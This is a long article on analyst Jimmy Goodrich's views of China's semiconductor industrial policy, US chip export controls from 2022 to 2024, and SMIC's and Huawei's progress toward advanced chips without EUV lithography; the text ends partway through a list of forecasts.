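# Jimmy Goodrich on China's semiconductor industry and US chip export controls

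## Goodrich's career and the dispute over chips

Jimmy Goodrich is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy who works mainly on semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars, weapons and AI data centres. In 2014 China adopted a national plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Since 2018 the US government has tried to slow that effort with export controls, which require a licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools and know-how abroad. Goodrich spent nearly a decade representing the American companies that sell chips to China and is now a researcher on Chinese industrial policy.

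Goodrich began his career in China, where he spent seven years in the technology sector. According to The Conference Board's *Jimmy Goodrich*, he worked there for Cisco Systems, the public affairs consultancy APCO Worldwide, and a Beijing office that represents American technology companies. At Cisco he directed government affairs for Greater China. He moved to Washington in 2012 and ran China policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. In 2015 he joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for the US chip industry. As its vice president for global policy, he was responsible for trade, supply chains, export controls and China.

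Goodrich is now a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) and a consultant for RAND, a policy research organisation. IGCC's *Jimmy Goodrich*, the source for both titles, also states that he advises Western technology firms, start-ups, venture capital firms and investors on China, but does not name these clients. Some of them may gain or lose from the policies he comments on, which is relevant to weighing his views.

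### The chip supply chain

Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. Engineers design both with specialised software (electronic design automation, or EDA). Many design companies, including Nvidia and AMD, the best-known American designers of AI chips, are "fabless", meaning they own no factories. American firms lead in design. Chinese firms had 16 percent of the fabless market in 2020, ranking third behind American and Taiwanese firms, according to SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021).

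A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. A company that makes chips to other firms' designs is called a foundry. Taiwan's TSMC is the leading foundry, and SMIC is China's most advanced. Each generation of manufacturing, or process node, is labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Chips at 28 nanometres or above are called mature-node (or legacy) chips and are used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. In 2021 both the United States and China relied on Taiwan and South Korea for all their chips below 10 nanometres.

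Fabs buy their machines from a small group of toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The hardest machines to replace are those for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the newest type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and Chinese fabs have no access to it. They use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type and can get finer lines from it by multipatterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way, including AI chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei.

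The last step is packaging, in which a plant cuts up the finished wafer, tests the chips, and encloses and connects them. China is strong in conventional packaging, and its contractors held 38 percent of the outsourced assembly and test market in 2020. But TSMC leads in advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one.

AI depends on a narrow part of the chip industry. Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Both take enormous processing power, or compute, most of which comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), logic chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU sits idle if its data doesn't arrive quickly, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside the processor and use advanced packaging to connect the two. CSIS calls this the basic blueprint for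 all advanced AI chips, and cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market.

A government that can influence one lithography company, three memory makers and a few foundries and toolmakers can affect most of the world's supply of AI chips. The supply of mature-node chips is harder to influence this way because many more companies can make them.

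### What the chip industry argued

In April 2016 Goodrich testified for SIA before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's *April 27, 2016 Hearing Transcript* (2016) is the fullest record here of him speaking for the association. He said China wanted an "end-to-end completely indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". China had announced such goals before, he said, but this time large sums backed them: a $21 billion national investment fund (the Big Fund), some $25 billion in local funds, and nearly $20 billion in completed or proposed takeovers in the chip industry since 2014.

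His main worry was overcapacity. When a state pays for factories that the market would not have built, output rises faster than demand, prices drop, and companies without state backing can no longer earn enough to keep investing. He pointed to LED lighting, solar and wind. As China's subsidised share of world capacity in such industries went from zero to "say" 25 percent, average operating margins fell from 25 percent to five, and some struggling LED firms ended up selling themselves to Chinese buyers. The figures were a rough illustration, and he was careful not to predict the same for chips. Chinese firms then had about three percent of the world chip market and met about nine percent of their own country's demand. (SIA put the world share at 7.6 percent in 2021.)

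The commission's chairman, Dennis Shea, found the written testimony too gentle. It attributed criticism of China to "industry experts" rather than to SIA, and Shea asked whether Goodrich was pulling his punches. Goodrich answered that the association took a middle position because China's policy was new and its results were hard to foresee. The association also had a commercial reason for caution. China was the American industry's largest and fastest-growing market, and Goodrich called access to it critical in the same testimony.

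Another commissioner, Katherine Tobin, asked why the United States should care about integrating China into the global chip industry. Goodrich replied that chips were a priority from President Xi Jinping down, and that there was "very little that we can do" to prevent China from growing the industry. SIA thought it better to steer China towards areas where it had some comparative advantage, such as smartphone components, and away from projects like a new $24 billion state memory company. He asked for more federal money for long-range research but did not ask for export controls. Six years later, the US government set out to hold back the most advanced part of China's chip industry.

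By 2020 the controls had begun to affect SIA's members directly. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to Huawei, and in May 2020 it extended US licensing requirements to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American equipment. SIA was concerned but thought the rule was less damaging than earlier proposals. When the government widened the restrictions that August, SIA said it was "surprised and concerned" in its *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020).

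The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that losing sales in China would leave American chip companies with less to spend on the next generation of chips. The companies earned over 80 percent of their revenue abroad, it told the Commerce Department, and they put that revenue back into research, which kept them ahead (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2020). Its 2021 white paper cited a study that estimated that expanded or complete decoupling from China would reduce American firms' global market share by 8 to 18 percent and eliminate up to 124,000 US jobs. It is plausible that lost sales would reduce research spending, but the study looked at a much wider break with China than any set of controls on advanced chips, so its estimates are of little use for predicting the losses from the later rules.

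The same paper criticized Chinese subsidies much more harshly than the 2016 testimony had. SIA now estimated that China was investing well over $150 billion in semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. It cited an OECD study of 21 chip companies in which four Chinese state-backed firms had received 98 percent of all below-market borrowing. SIA considered state purchases of company shares on terms no private investor would offer to be among the most distorting subsidies, and it wanted new World Trade Organization rules against them. It said export controls should be "multilateral, narrow, and targeted" where national security required them.

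SIA's main answer to Chinese competition, though, was for the United States to "run faster" with the help of public money. The Senate had just passed a bill with $52 billion for semiconductors, and SIA wanted the House to follow. Congress enacted the funding in 2022 as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays for chip factories and research in the United States. IGCC credits Goodrich with a key role in securing it. IGCC is his own institute, but the claim fits his job at the time and SIA's priorities.

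### Three rounds of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced the first big round on 7 October 2022. Earlier rules had mostly targeted named companies such as Huawei. These covered China as a whole. As BIS set out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or to supply Chinese fabs that made any of the following:

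- logic chips with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, which is storage memory, with 128 layers or more

BIS would review licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs with a presumption of denial, and those for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help develop or produce chips at certain Chinese fabs. BIS justified the rules by saying that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The US Government Accountability Office reports in *Export Controls* (2024) that BIS enforced the rules before public comment had closed, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling.

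SIA responded within hours. In *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), it accepted the security goal and asked the government to target the rules and coordinate them with other countries. Its formal comments of January 2023, *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), were sharper, calling the controls "novel and complex unilateral" measures. The practical objection was to their being unilateral. If only American toolmakers stopped selling to a Chinese fab, the fab could buy from Japanese or Dutch competitors, and the United States would lose the revenue without denying China much. The government evidently saw the problem too and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools.

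By mid-2023 the dispute was over whether to tighten the controls further. In July SIA warned against "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" in its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023). It argued that the loss of Chinese sales would undermine the CHIPS and Science Act, because Washington would be cutting the income of an industry it was subsidising. The next day Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for tighter rules in *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023) and said the White House must put national security "ahead of commercial interests".

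On 17 October 2023, BIS issued the update McCaul had sought. Nvidia had designed chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just below the 2022 limits, and the new rules were largely meant to close that gap. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that BIS began to assess chips by their total processing performance and their performance density, which is roughly performance relative to size. BIS also added detail to the controls on chipmaking tools and extended the chip restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so that a firm could not buy through an office in another country. SIA repeated its objection that broad, unilateral controls would push customers towards other suppliers.

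It is unclear how much of this last argument to attribute to Goodrich, since his biographies do not say when he left the association. In February 2024, CSIS published a commentary under his own name, "Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings in the Middle East". It is a small sign of a different emphasis, because it called on companies to be careful, while SIA's statements had asked the government to be careful.

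The third round, on 2 December 2024, targeted the parts around the AI processor. Chinese firms could no longer buy the most powerful Nvidia chips, but they could still buy HBM in large quantities, and Huawei needed it for its own AI chips. BIS restricted sales of all but the older, slower versions. It also added tools for making HBM, tools for advanced packaging, and equipment that makes multipatterning easier to the control list. Another 140 companies went on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements.

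With the December rules, the United States also claimed more authority over foreign companies than under any previous rules. The foreign direct product rule lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. BIS extended that rule to chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment. According to CSIS, this could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions because they had adopted similar controls. South Korea had not, so the rule applied to its toolmakers even when they exported from South Korea.

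CSIS identifies the same aims behind all three rounds of controls: to keep advanced AI chips out of China, to stop China from obtaining or making substitutes, and to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced products. The last aim is close to what SIA had been asking for. By 2024 the industry and the government agreed that some controls were necessary and that most of the trade should continue, but they disagreed about which sales to restrict and how many allies had to support the restrictions. Washington has changed the limits several times since, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

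## How China's industrial policy works and what it is for

Goodrich explains Chinese industrial policy with two ideas. The "venture capital state" is his term for Beijing's practice of backing many competing firms and accepting that most will fail. The purpose of this spending is what he calls a "fortress economy", which Xi Jinping wants to be able to keep working through sanctions, supply cut-offs or war. The two ideas are independent, since a government could place venture-style bets purely for growth, or build a fortress by rigid central planning. They also differ in evidence, because Goodrich set out the venture capital state in conversation and the fortress economy in a research paper with 87 footnotes.

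### The venture capital state

Goodrich described the spending in an interview for the Hoover Institution on 2 December 2024, the day of the third round of US controls. He said Beijing sets a long-range target, such as its 2030 goal for chips, and deliberately gives little guidance on how to reach it. By his account, provincial governors, mayors, the heads of state-owned companies and private entrepreneurs work that out. Much of the money comes from local government financing vehicles, companies that cities and provinces use to borrow and invest. Goodrich said some of the firms that benefit don't know they are part of a plan. They are in the industry for the profit, and the government's interest makes it easier for them to raise capital.

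The government often funds several firms for the same task. In chips, it might pay two or three companies to make the same product. In supercomputing, it has kept four or five developers in competition and picked the best for deployment. Goodrich, as others had before him, compared the government to an investor who needs only a few successes to pay for the failures. He called the waste "kind of by design". He also thought the Chinese political system tolerated failed investments better than the American one, where a single bankruptcy like that of the solar company Solyndra could weaken support for industrial policy.

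China differs from a venture fund in how it ends investments. A venture fund earns its return by selling its stakes in the companies that succeed, and it stops funding the ones that fail. Goodrich said that China "doesn't know how to exit", unlike Taiwan and South Korea. The Taiwanese government started with 48.5 percent of TSMC, shielded it from market pressure for over two decades, and gave tax credits for factory equipment. Once TSMC succeeded, the government reduced its investment and support. South Korea did the same with Samsung and LG.

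The RAND report *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) draws the same contrast. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan scaled back state intervention as they approached the technological frontier, while China is increasing it. DiPippo has written with Goodrich, so the report is not fully independent of him, but much of it is based on company filings and official statistics.

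Goodrich also criticised who receives the money. In other East Asian economies, private companies carried out most industrial policy. In China, he said, the vast majority of government money goes to state-owned groups rather than firms like Tencent and Alibaba. He gave no figures. DiPippo and colleagues describe something closer to a division of labour. Beijing reserves upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries for state-owned companies. It leaves faster-moving industries such as AI, electric vehicles and drones to private firms, which it steers through incentives, regulation and sometimes small shareholdings with special voting rights.

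Goodrich gave Huawei as his example of a newer model, in which private firms work alongside the state bodies that used to run such projects. Huawei contributes its management and research skills, and its partners include the state-owned SMIC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He wasn't sure the model would spread and said Huawei might be "a one off".

The Chinese state has also moved into venture capital, partly because private investors have pulled back. Goodrich attributed their retreat to the pandemic, slower growth and the government's crackdown on internet companies, which had made many technology investors rich. The government is now the main investor in many Chinese venture funds. Public investors, he said, care about jobs and whether a new factory will open in their district, while private investors care about whether a product will succeed over five or ten years. But he thought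 the state might fund difficult technologies that private investors find too slow.

### What the money buys

Government guidance funds are the closest thing in this system to venture capital. A government puts in the first money and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose the investments. By 2025 these funds had over 13 trillion yuan in commitments and had invested about half of it.

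Many of China's government investment funds don't operate much like venture capital funds. DiPippo and colleagues report that more than half of local funds required start-ups to buy back their shares if they missed targets for revenue or a stock-market listing, which made the investment something like a loan. The funds typically ran for six or seven years, while many firms with difficult technologies need 12 to 15. Local funds also had to invest in their own area, so money often went to weak local companies, and several cities paid for the same kinds of chip and electric-car factories.

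This is hard to reconcile with Goodrich's remark about tolerance for failure. Beijing may be able to tolerate many failures across the country, but local officials whose careers depend on short-term results have good reason to avoid them. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines against judging funds on a single project or a single year's losses, which suggests that officials were not already tolerant of failure.

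The Big Fund for semiconductors has done better financially. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 200 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the first round backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and suppliers of equipment and materials such as NAURA. The fund reported a 125 percent return on that round between 2014 and 2019. Part of this return came from shares in listed companies, but share prices are a poor measure of technical progress. In 2022, senior managers were investigated for corruption and accused of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

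Local governments, which make many of the investments, are now short of cash. They had relied on selling land to property developers, and those sales collapsed after Beijing restricted developers' borrowing in 2020. DiPippo and colleagues found that direct subsidies disclosed by 5,377 listed companies rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. Tax breaks for listed companies also peaked in 2022. Listed companies account for only about nine percent of China's economic output, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of the overall scale.

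In the Hoover Institution interview, Goodrich said China could probably keep paying for its industrial policy, since even an economy with no growth can devote a large share of its output to technology. The RAND findings support this view for the central government. It and the state's policy banks can still borrow on a large scale, even though the combined government deficit reached 9 percent of GDP in 2025.

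Beijing increasingly requires state-owned companies and public bodies to buy Chinese technology, and it gives domestic goods a 20 percent price advantage in government tenders. These policies move part of the cost of supporting Chinese industry from the government's budget to the buyers, where it is harder to measure.

Most of the studies that DiPippo and colleagues review find that the support does little for productivity. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that misallocated resources had lowered China's total factor productivity (how efficiently it turns labour, capital and technology into output) by about 1.2 percent, and its GDP by up to 2 percent. A study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research found that more productive firms were less likely to get subsidies. Among the firms that did get them, productivity often stagnated or fell, even as they hired more people.

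These are averages, however, and it is fairer to judge a venture capital state by its winners. China now makes well over half of the world's electric vehicles and dominates solar panels and batteries. DiPippo and colleagues suggest that the competition that made these industries so fast and cheap also led to duplicate factories and price wars. They are cautious about how much credit the policy deserves, because Beijing often increases support for industries that are already doing well.

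Xi seems less comfortable with the waste than "by design" implies. In July 2025 he questioned whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. In March 2026 the State Council announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. If Beijing enforces the list, the system will look less like the one Goodrich described in 2024, and there may be less competition as well as less waste.

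### The fortress economy

How much waste a government should accept depends on its goals. A second supplier that loses money is a poor investment in normal times but valuable during a blockade. *China's Evolving Fortress Economy* (Goodrich, 2024) argues that Xi is preparing for such emergencies. Commentators had already applied the phrase "fortress economy" to Russia and China. Goodrich added a study of the recurring terms in the party's speeches, policy documents and official commentary, tracing how they moved from Xi's speeches into plans and budgets.

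Goodrich starts in 2014, when Xi urged officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", which means working out what the country would need in the worst conditions. Xi repeated this more than half a dozen times between 2015 and 2019. In January 2019 he warned officials to watch for "black swans" and "gray rhinos". Goodrich points out that Xi was explicitly talking about the international situation, though commentators took him to mean economic trouble at home.

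The pandemic led Xi to turn the warnings into an economic programme. In April 2020 he spoke for the first time of "extreme situations" and called for a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running through them. He wanted at least one alternative source for important products. He also wanted the rest of the world to depend more on Chinese supply chains, so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. A month later he proposed "dual circulation", a strategy of relying more on domestic demand while continuing to trade. Some people abroad feared that China was decoupling from the world economy, but Xi denied it.

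The 14th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March 2021, contained security strategies for food, energy and finance, and six projects, including grain stores, oil and gas exploration, and plants to turn coal into liquid fuel. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western governments imposed sanctions, Xi spoke of extreme situations more often. In May 2023 he told the party's national security commission to plan for the worst case. A Chinese scholar told the state-run *Global Times* that this meant the danger of war. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced spending of over one trillion yuan (about $140 billion), to be funded by very long-term bonds.

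### What speeches can show

Speeches on their own are weak evidence of what a leader intends. Xi may have reasons to sound alarmed even if he isn't. Party journals also repeat his phrases, so a dozen articles about worst-case thinking are not independent evidence. Goodrich also searched for particular terms without comparing them to others. He notes that the word "risk" appears 52 times in the 14th Five-Year Plan, but without a count for earlier plans, it is hard to know whether that is a lot.

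The bonds are better evidence because they cost money. Goodrich thinks Xi would be unlikely to spend so much money and political capital unless he believed the risk of conflict was rising. One trillion yuan is nearly three times the size of the Big Fund's latest round. But the money was for major national strategies as well as security, and the security projects included farmland, flood protection and a national water network, which most governments would want whether or not they expected a conflict. DiPippo and colleagues report that bonds of the same type also financed about 150 billion yuan of subsidies in 2024 for households that replaced old cars and appliances.

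Goodrich considers whether Xi is simply learning from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He answers that Xi uses the phrase "extreme situations" when talking about dangers from abroad, and that China's measures match those a country would probably take if it thought war was becoming more likely. The measures do fit that explanation, but they are weak evidence for it, since a government that feared another pandemic would also stockpile grain and look for alternative suppliers.

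He also considers whether Xi uses foreign threats as a convenient excuse to tighten his control at home. He calls this speculation and replies that Xi was already firmly in charge by 2018, when China removed the presidential term limit, and that the warnings about foreign threats increased later. That is reasonable, but a leader who is secure in power can still find a foreign threat useful.

Goodrich does not claim to know what the fortress is for. China's leaders may think a war over Taiwan is inevitable, or they may hope that being able to survive one will deter their enemies. His documents support the narrower claim that since 2020 Xi has made self-sufficiency a priority and has begun to pay for it. DiPippo and colleagues found a similar shift when they counted phrases in Chinese academic journals between 2015 and 2025. Terms for self-reliance grew fastest, and terms for employment and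 wages came last. They acknowledge that this measures what scholars write about, not where the money goes.

Goodrich's 2024 paper is mostly about grain, fuel and reserves, with little on chips. Chips are much more prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China published in March 2026. Beijing promises in the plan to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies where it still depends on foreigners. Goodrich had highlighted that phrase in an IGCC post in November 2025, after the party released its proposals for the plan.

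### Industrial policy for AI

Goodrich turned to AI in June 2025 as the third of five authors on a RAND paper, *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025). It examines state support for China's whole AI industry, from chips to applications. It concludes that this support will probably speed up China's progress, although private technology firms have driven most of the growth so far.

According to ChinaTalk, nearly a quarter of government guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. But Chan and colleagues think money helps least at the chip layer, where they expect the bottleneck that US-led controls have created to be hard to overcome even with massive state support. They also criticise how inefficiently China allocates AI chips among companies. Because compute is scarce, Chinese companies have to choose between improving their models now and investing in protection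 against future sanctions.

China is linking its data centres into a national network to get more out of its computing hardware. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, traces the project to 2021 and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The government wants to move more data processing from the crowded east to western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, renewable power is plentiful, and lower temperatures reduce the cost of cooling. ORCA (2026), an Indian research group, counts eight computing hubs and ten major data-centre clusters, with investments of over 43.5 billion yuan.

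The results have been mixed. In his summary of the RAND paper *China's AI industrial policy* (2025), lead author Kyle Chan notes that some of the data centres are poorly built and that China still has far less compute than the United States. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the plan as an attempt to get more from existing hardware because of US controls. The network would pool compute across the country and send work wherever there is capacity.

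China develops talent partly through laboratories that local governments have set up, such as the Shanghai AI Lab. These laboratories also do foundational research and create industry standards. Cities also offer cash, such as the one-time allowance of 1.6 to 3 million yuan that Shenzhen pays its top recruits, according to DiPippo and colleagues. Goodrich said in the Hoover interview that China still attracted fewer leading foreign scientists than it wanted, because most preferred the greater freedom of laboratories in the West, Japan or South Korea.

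Private firms lead in AI models. One of them, DeepSeek, grew with little state help. Policymakers and companies favour open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a way to win users from American platforms. Among AI applications, policymakers are especially interested in robotics and industrial automation. The party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan include an "AI+" initiative to embed AI across all sectors (Kong and Li, 2026, *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*).

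This interest in applications fits what Chan reports about the government's aims. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Policymakers want an AI industry that raises productivity across the economy and can withstand sanctions, and are not focused on being first to build AGI. Chan (2026) made the same point about AGI to a House committee in April. The government's priorities may partly reflect its shortage of compute, which gives it good reason to prefer goals that need less, and they could change if chips became plentiful.

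Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) see the aims as less stable. In their view, Chinese leaders use technology to promote growth when they feel behind and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. If so, the current emphasis on productivity may be temporary. The fortress economy also explains only part of China's AI policy. Fear of sanctions helps explain the spending on domestic chips much more than the effort to spread AI through health care and education. Chan and colleagues expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States in AI and saw limited compute as one of its main handicaps.

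## How far China's chip industry can catch up

How long China stays short of compute depends mainly on what its own factories can make. In *China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy*, Goodrich (2024) forecast that China would likely be a "fast-follower" for the foreseeable future, "perennially challenged in keeping pace with global leaders". He published this on 29 May 2024, the day after China announced the $47.5 billion third round of the Big Fund, which he thought would help but could not close the technology gap by itself.

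Goodrich noted that China's share of the world's capacity for 300-millimetre wafers, the large silicon discs that modern fabs use, had risen from 12 percent in 2014 to nearly a quarter. Over the same decade, SMIC had tripled its revenue and become the world's third-largest foundry, and China was on pace to add more than 18 fabs in 2024. But he said China was still two or three generations behind Taiwan, South Korea and the United States in the most advanced logic chips, because it could not buy the best equipment.

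Goodrich's "fast-follower" prediction is hard to prove wrong because he gave no date and did not say how long a lag still counts as following fast. His separate expectations for mature-node chips, advanced logic and memory are easier to check.

### Mature-node chips

Goodrich expected China to do best in less advanced chips. China makes large numbers of electric vehicles, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and medical devices, which mostly don't need advanced chips. He also saw signs that China was building more chipmaking capacity than it needed. Chinese foundries were already in a price war, which had begun to hurt similar firms in Taiwan and South Korea.

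China went ahead with building new fabs. It spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and remains the world's largest buyer despite a pullback in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The oversupply is harder to judge from the spending figure, which also covers advanced fabs and doesn't show how much of the new fabs' capacity is in use.

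Goodrich may have been too cautious about China's chip equipment makers, which he described in 2024 as growing quickly from a low base. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic tools made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. NAURA is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support.

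Lithography is the exception. Its domestic share is only 18 percent, mostly in older and packaging tools. In March 2026 the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several other Chinese chip companies called their country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". The third Big Fund was supposed to help, but American Affairs reports that officials have been slow to pay it out after the earlier corruption scandals. The government is now redirecting the fund towards lithography and design software.

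### Advanced logic without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, or mask. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV light about 13.5. A single DUV exposure can print lines that repeat roughly every 80 nanometres, but the finest wires in SMIC's newest chips repeat every 32.5. To make them, SMIC has to multiply the lines after printing:

1. It prints a row of temporary ridges, far enough apart for one exposure.
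2. It coats the ridges with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each ridge.
3. It removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one and so doubles the number of lines.
4. For the finest layers, it uses those walls as new ridges and doubles the lines again.
5. It uses further masks to cut the lines into the shapes that the circuit needs.

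In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study for SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred that SMIC forms parts of its transistors this way, starting with ridges 128 nanometres apart and ending with lines 32 nanometres apart.

Each doubling adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, so a wafer spends longer in the fab and the fab needs more machines for the same output. The extra steps also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Each new pattern has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres, and a film slightly too thick changes the width of the lines.

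Small losses at each patterning step multiply. If, for illustration, each step left 99 percent of phone-sized chips without a fatal fault, 82 percent (0.99 to the power of 20) would still work after 20 steps, and only 55 percent after 60. An AI chip with five times the area has five times as many places for a fault, so its yield would be the phone chip's yield to the power of five.

| Illustrative yield | 20 patterning steps | 60 patterning steps |
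| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone chip | 82% | 55% |
| AI chip, five times as large | 37% | 5% |

If the wafer cost the same in both cases, the extra steps would raise the cost of a working phone chip by about half and that of a working AI chip more than sevenfold. In practice the wafer would also cost more. Chipmakers can recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty parts of a large chip, or by making several small chips and joining the good ones in one package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines whether China could make up for its older processes by combining advanced packaging with more SMIC wafers.

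SMIC's most advanced known process is N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it from a teardown of the Kirin 9030, the processor in a Huawei phone, and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than on TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but 38 percent less than on Intel's newest. The Kirin 9030 performs like the chips in leading Android phones from three years earlier, and it uses a lot of power. On one standard test, Apple's low-power processor core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

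Goodrich wrote in 2024 that China was trying to stretch its DUV tools to make 5-nanometre chips, which would still leave it two generations behind. By these measurements, it has not yet reached 5 nanometres. TSMC has since moved on to 2 nanometres, so SMIC is about three generations behind (5, 3 and 2), the top of the range Goodrich gave. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, but that it would be harder to develop than N+3 and would probably take longer and cost more.

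N+3 may also be of little use for AI. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that it won't be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and yields would be low. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that fabs can still use older lithography tools to make advanced AI chips at scale, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). The disagreement may be partly about what counts as viable, since a yield that would ruin a commercial foundry may be acceptable to a government that wants a fortress economy.

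In May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said the company would make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without EUV, using a chip-stacking technique called LogicFolding. The technique splits a block of logic between two chips and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires, so signals arrive sooner and the processor can run faster. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, and Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei about five years behind TSMC at present.

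The 1.4-nanometre label is misleading, though. Huawei counts the transistors in every layer and divides by the area of the package, while foundries count a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's method to an AMD AI chip due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million.

The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in Huawei's Mate 90 phones in October 2026. Huawei said the top models performed 31 percent better overall than the previous generation. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown which found that the lower chip holds mostly cache (fast temporary memory) and input and output circuits. The design therefore looks more like AMD's existing method of stacking cache on a processor than like folded logic. *Teardown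 shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) makes the same comparison but calls the results impressive. The technique works in a phone, but it is too early to judge the 2031 target. Stacking also uses more wafers, which are scarce at China's advanced fabs.

### A domestic lithography machine

China could avoid much of this repeated patterning if it had its own EUV machines. Former ASML engineers helped China build a prototype using parts from older ASML tools. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that the prototype, finished in early 2025, produces EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed a first exposed wafer among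 the milestones to watch for.

The light is still too weak. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate light source that produced just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600 watts, and a weaker source exposes fewer wafers per hour. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its source.

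A complete EUV machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, and a fab needs suitable light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks. According to American Affairs, the machines for writing EUV masks come mainly from one Intel-owned company and one Japanese company. TrendForce (2026) reports that Chinese chip executives have claimed breakthroughs in EUV lasers and optics but acknowledge that combining them is still a challenge.

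Forecasts vary widely:

- Experts who spoke to the Korea Herald doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).
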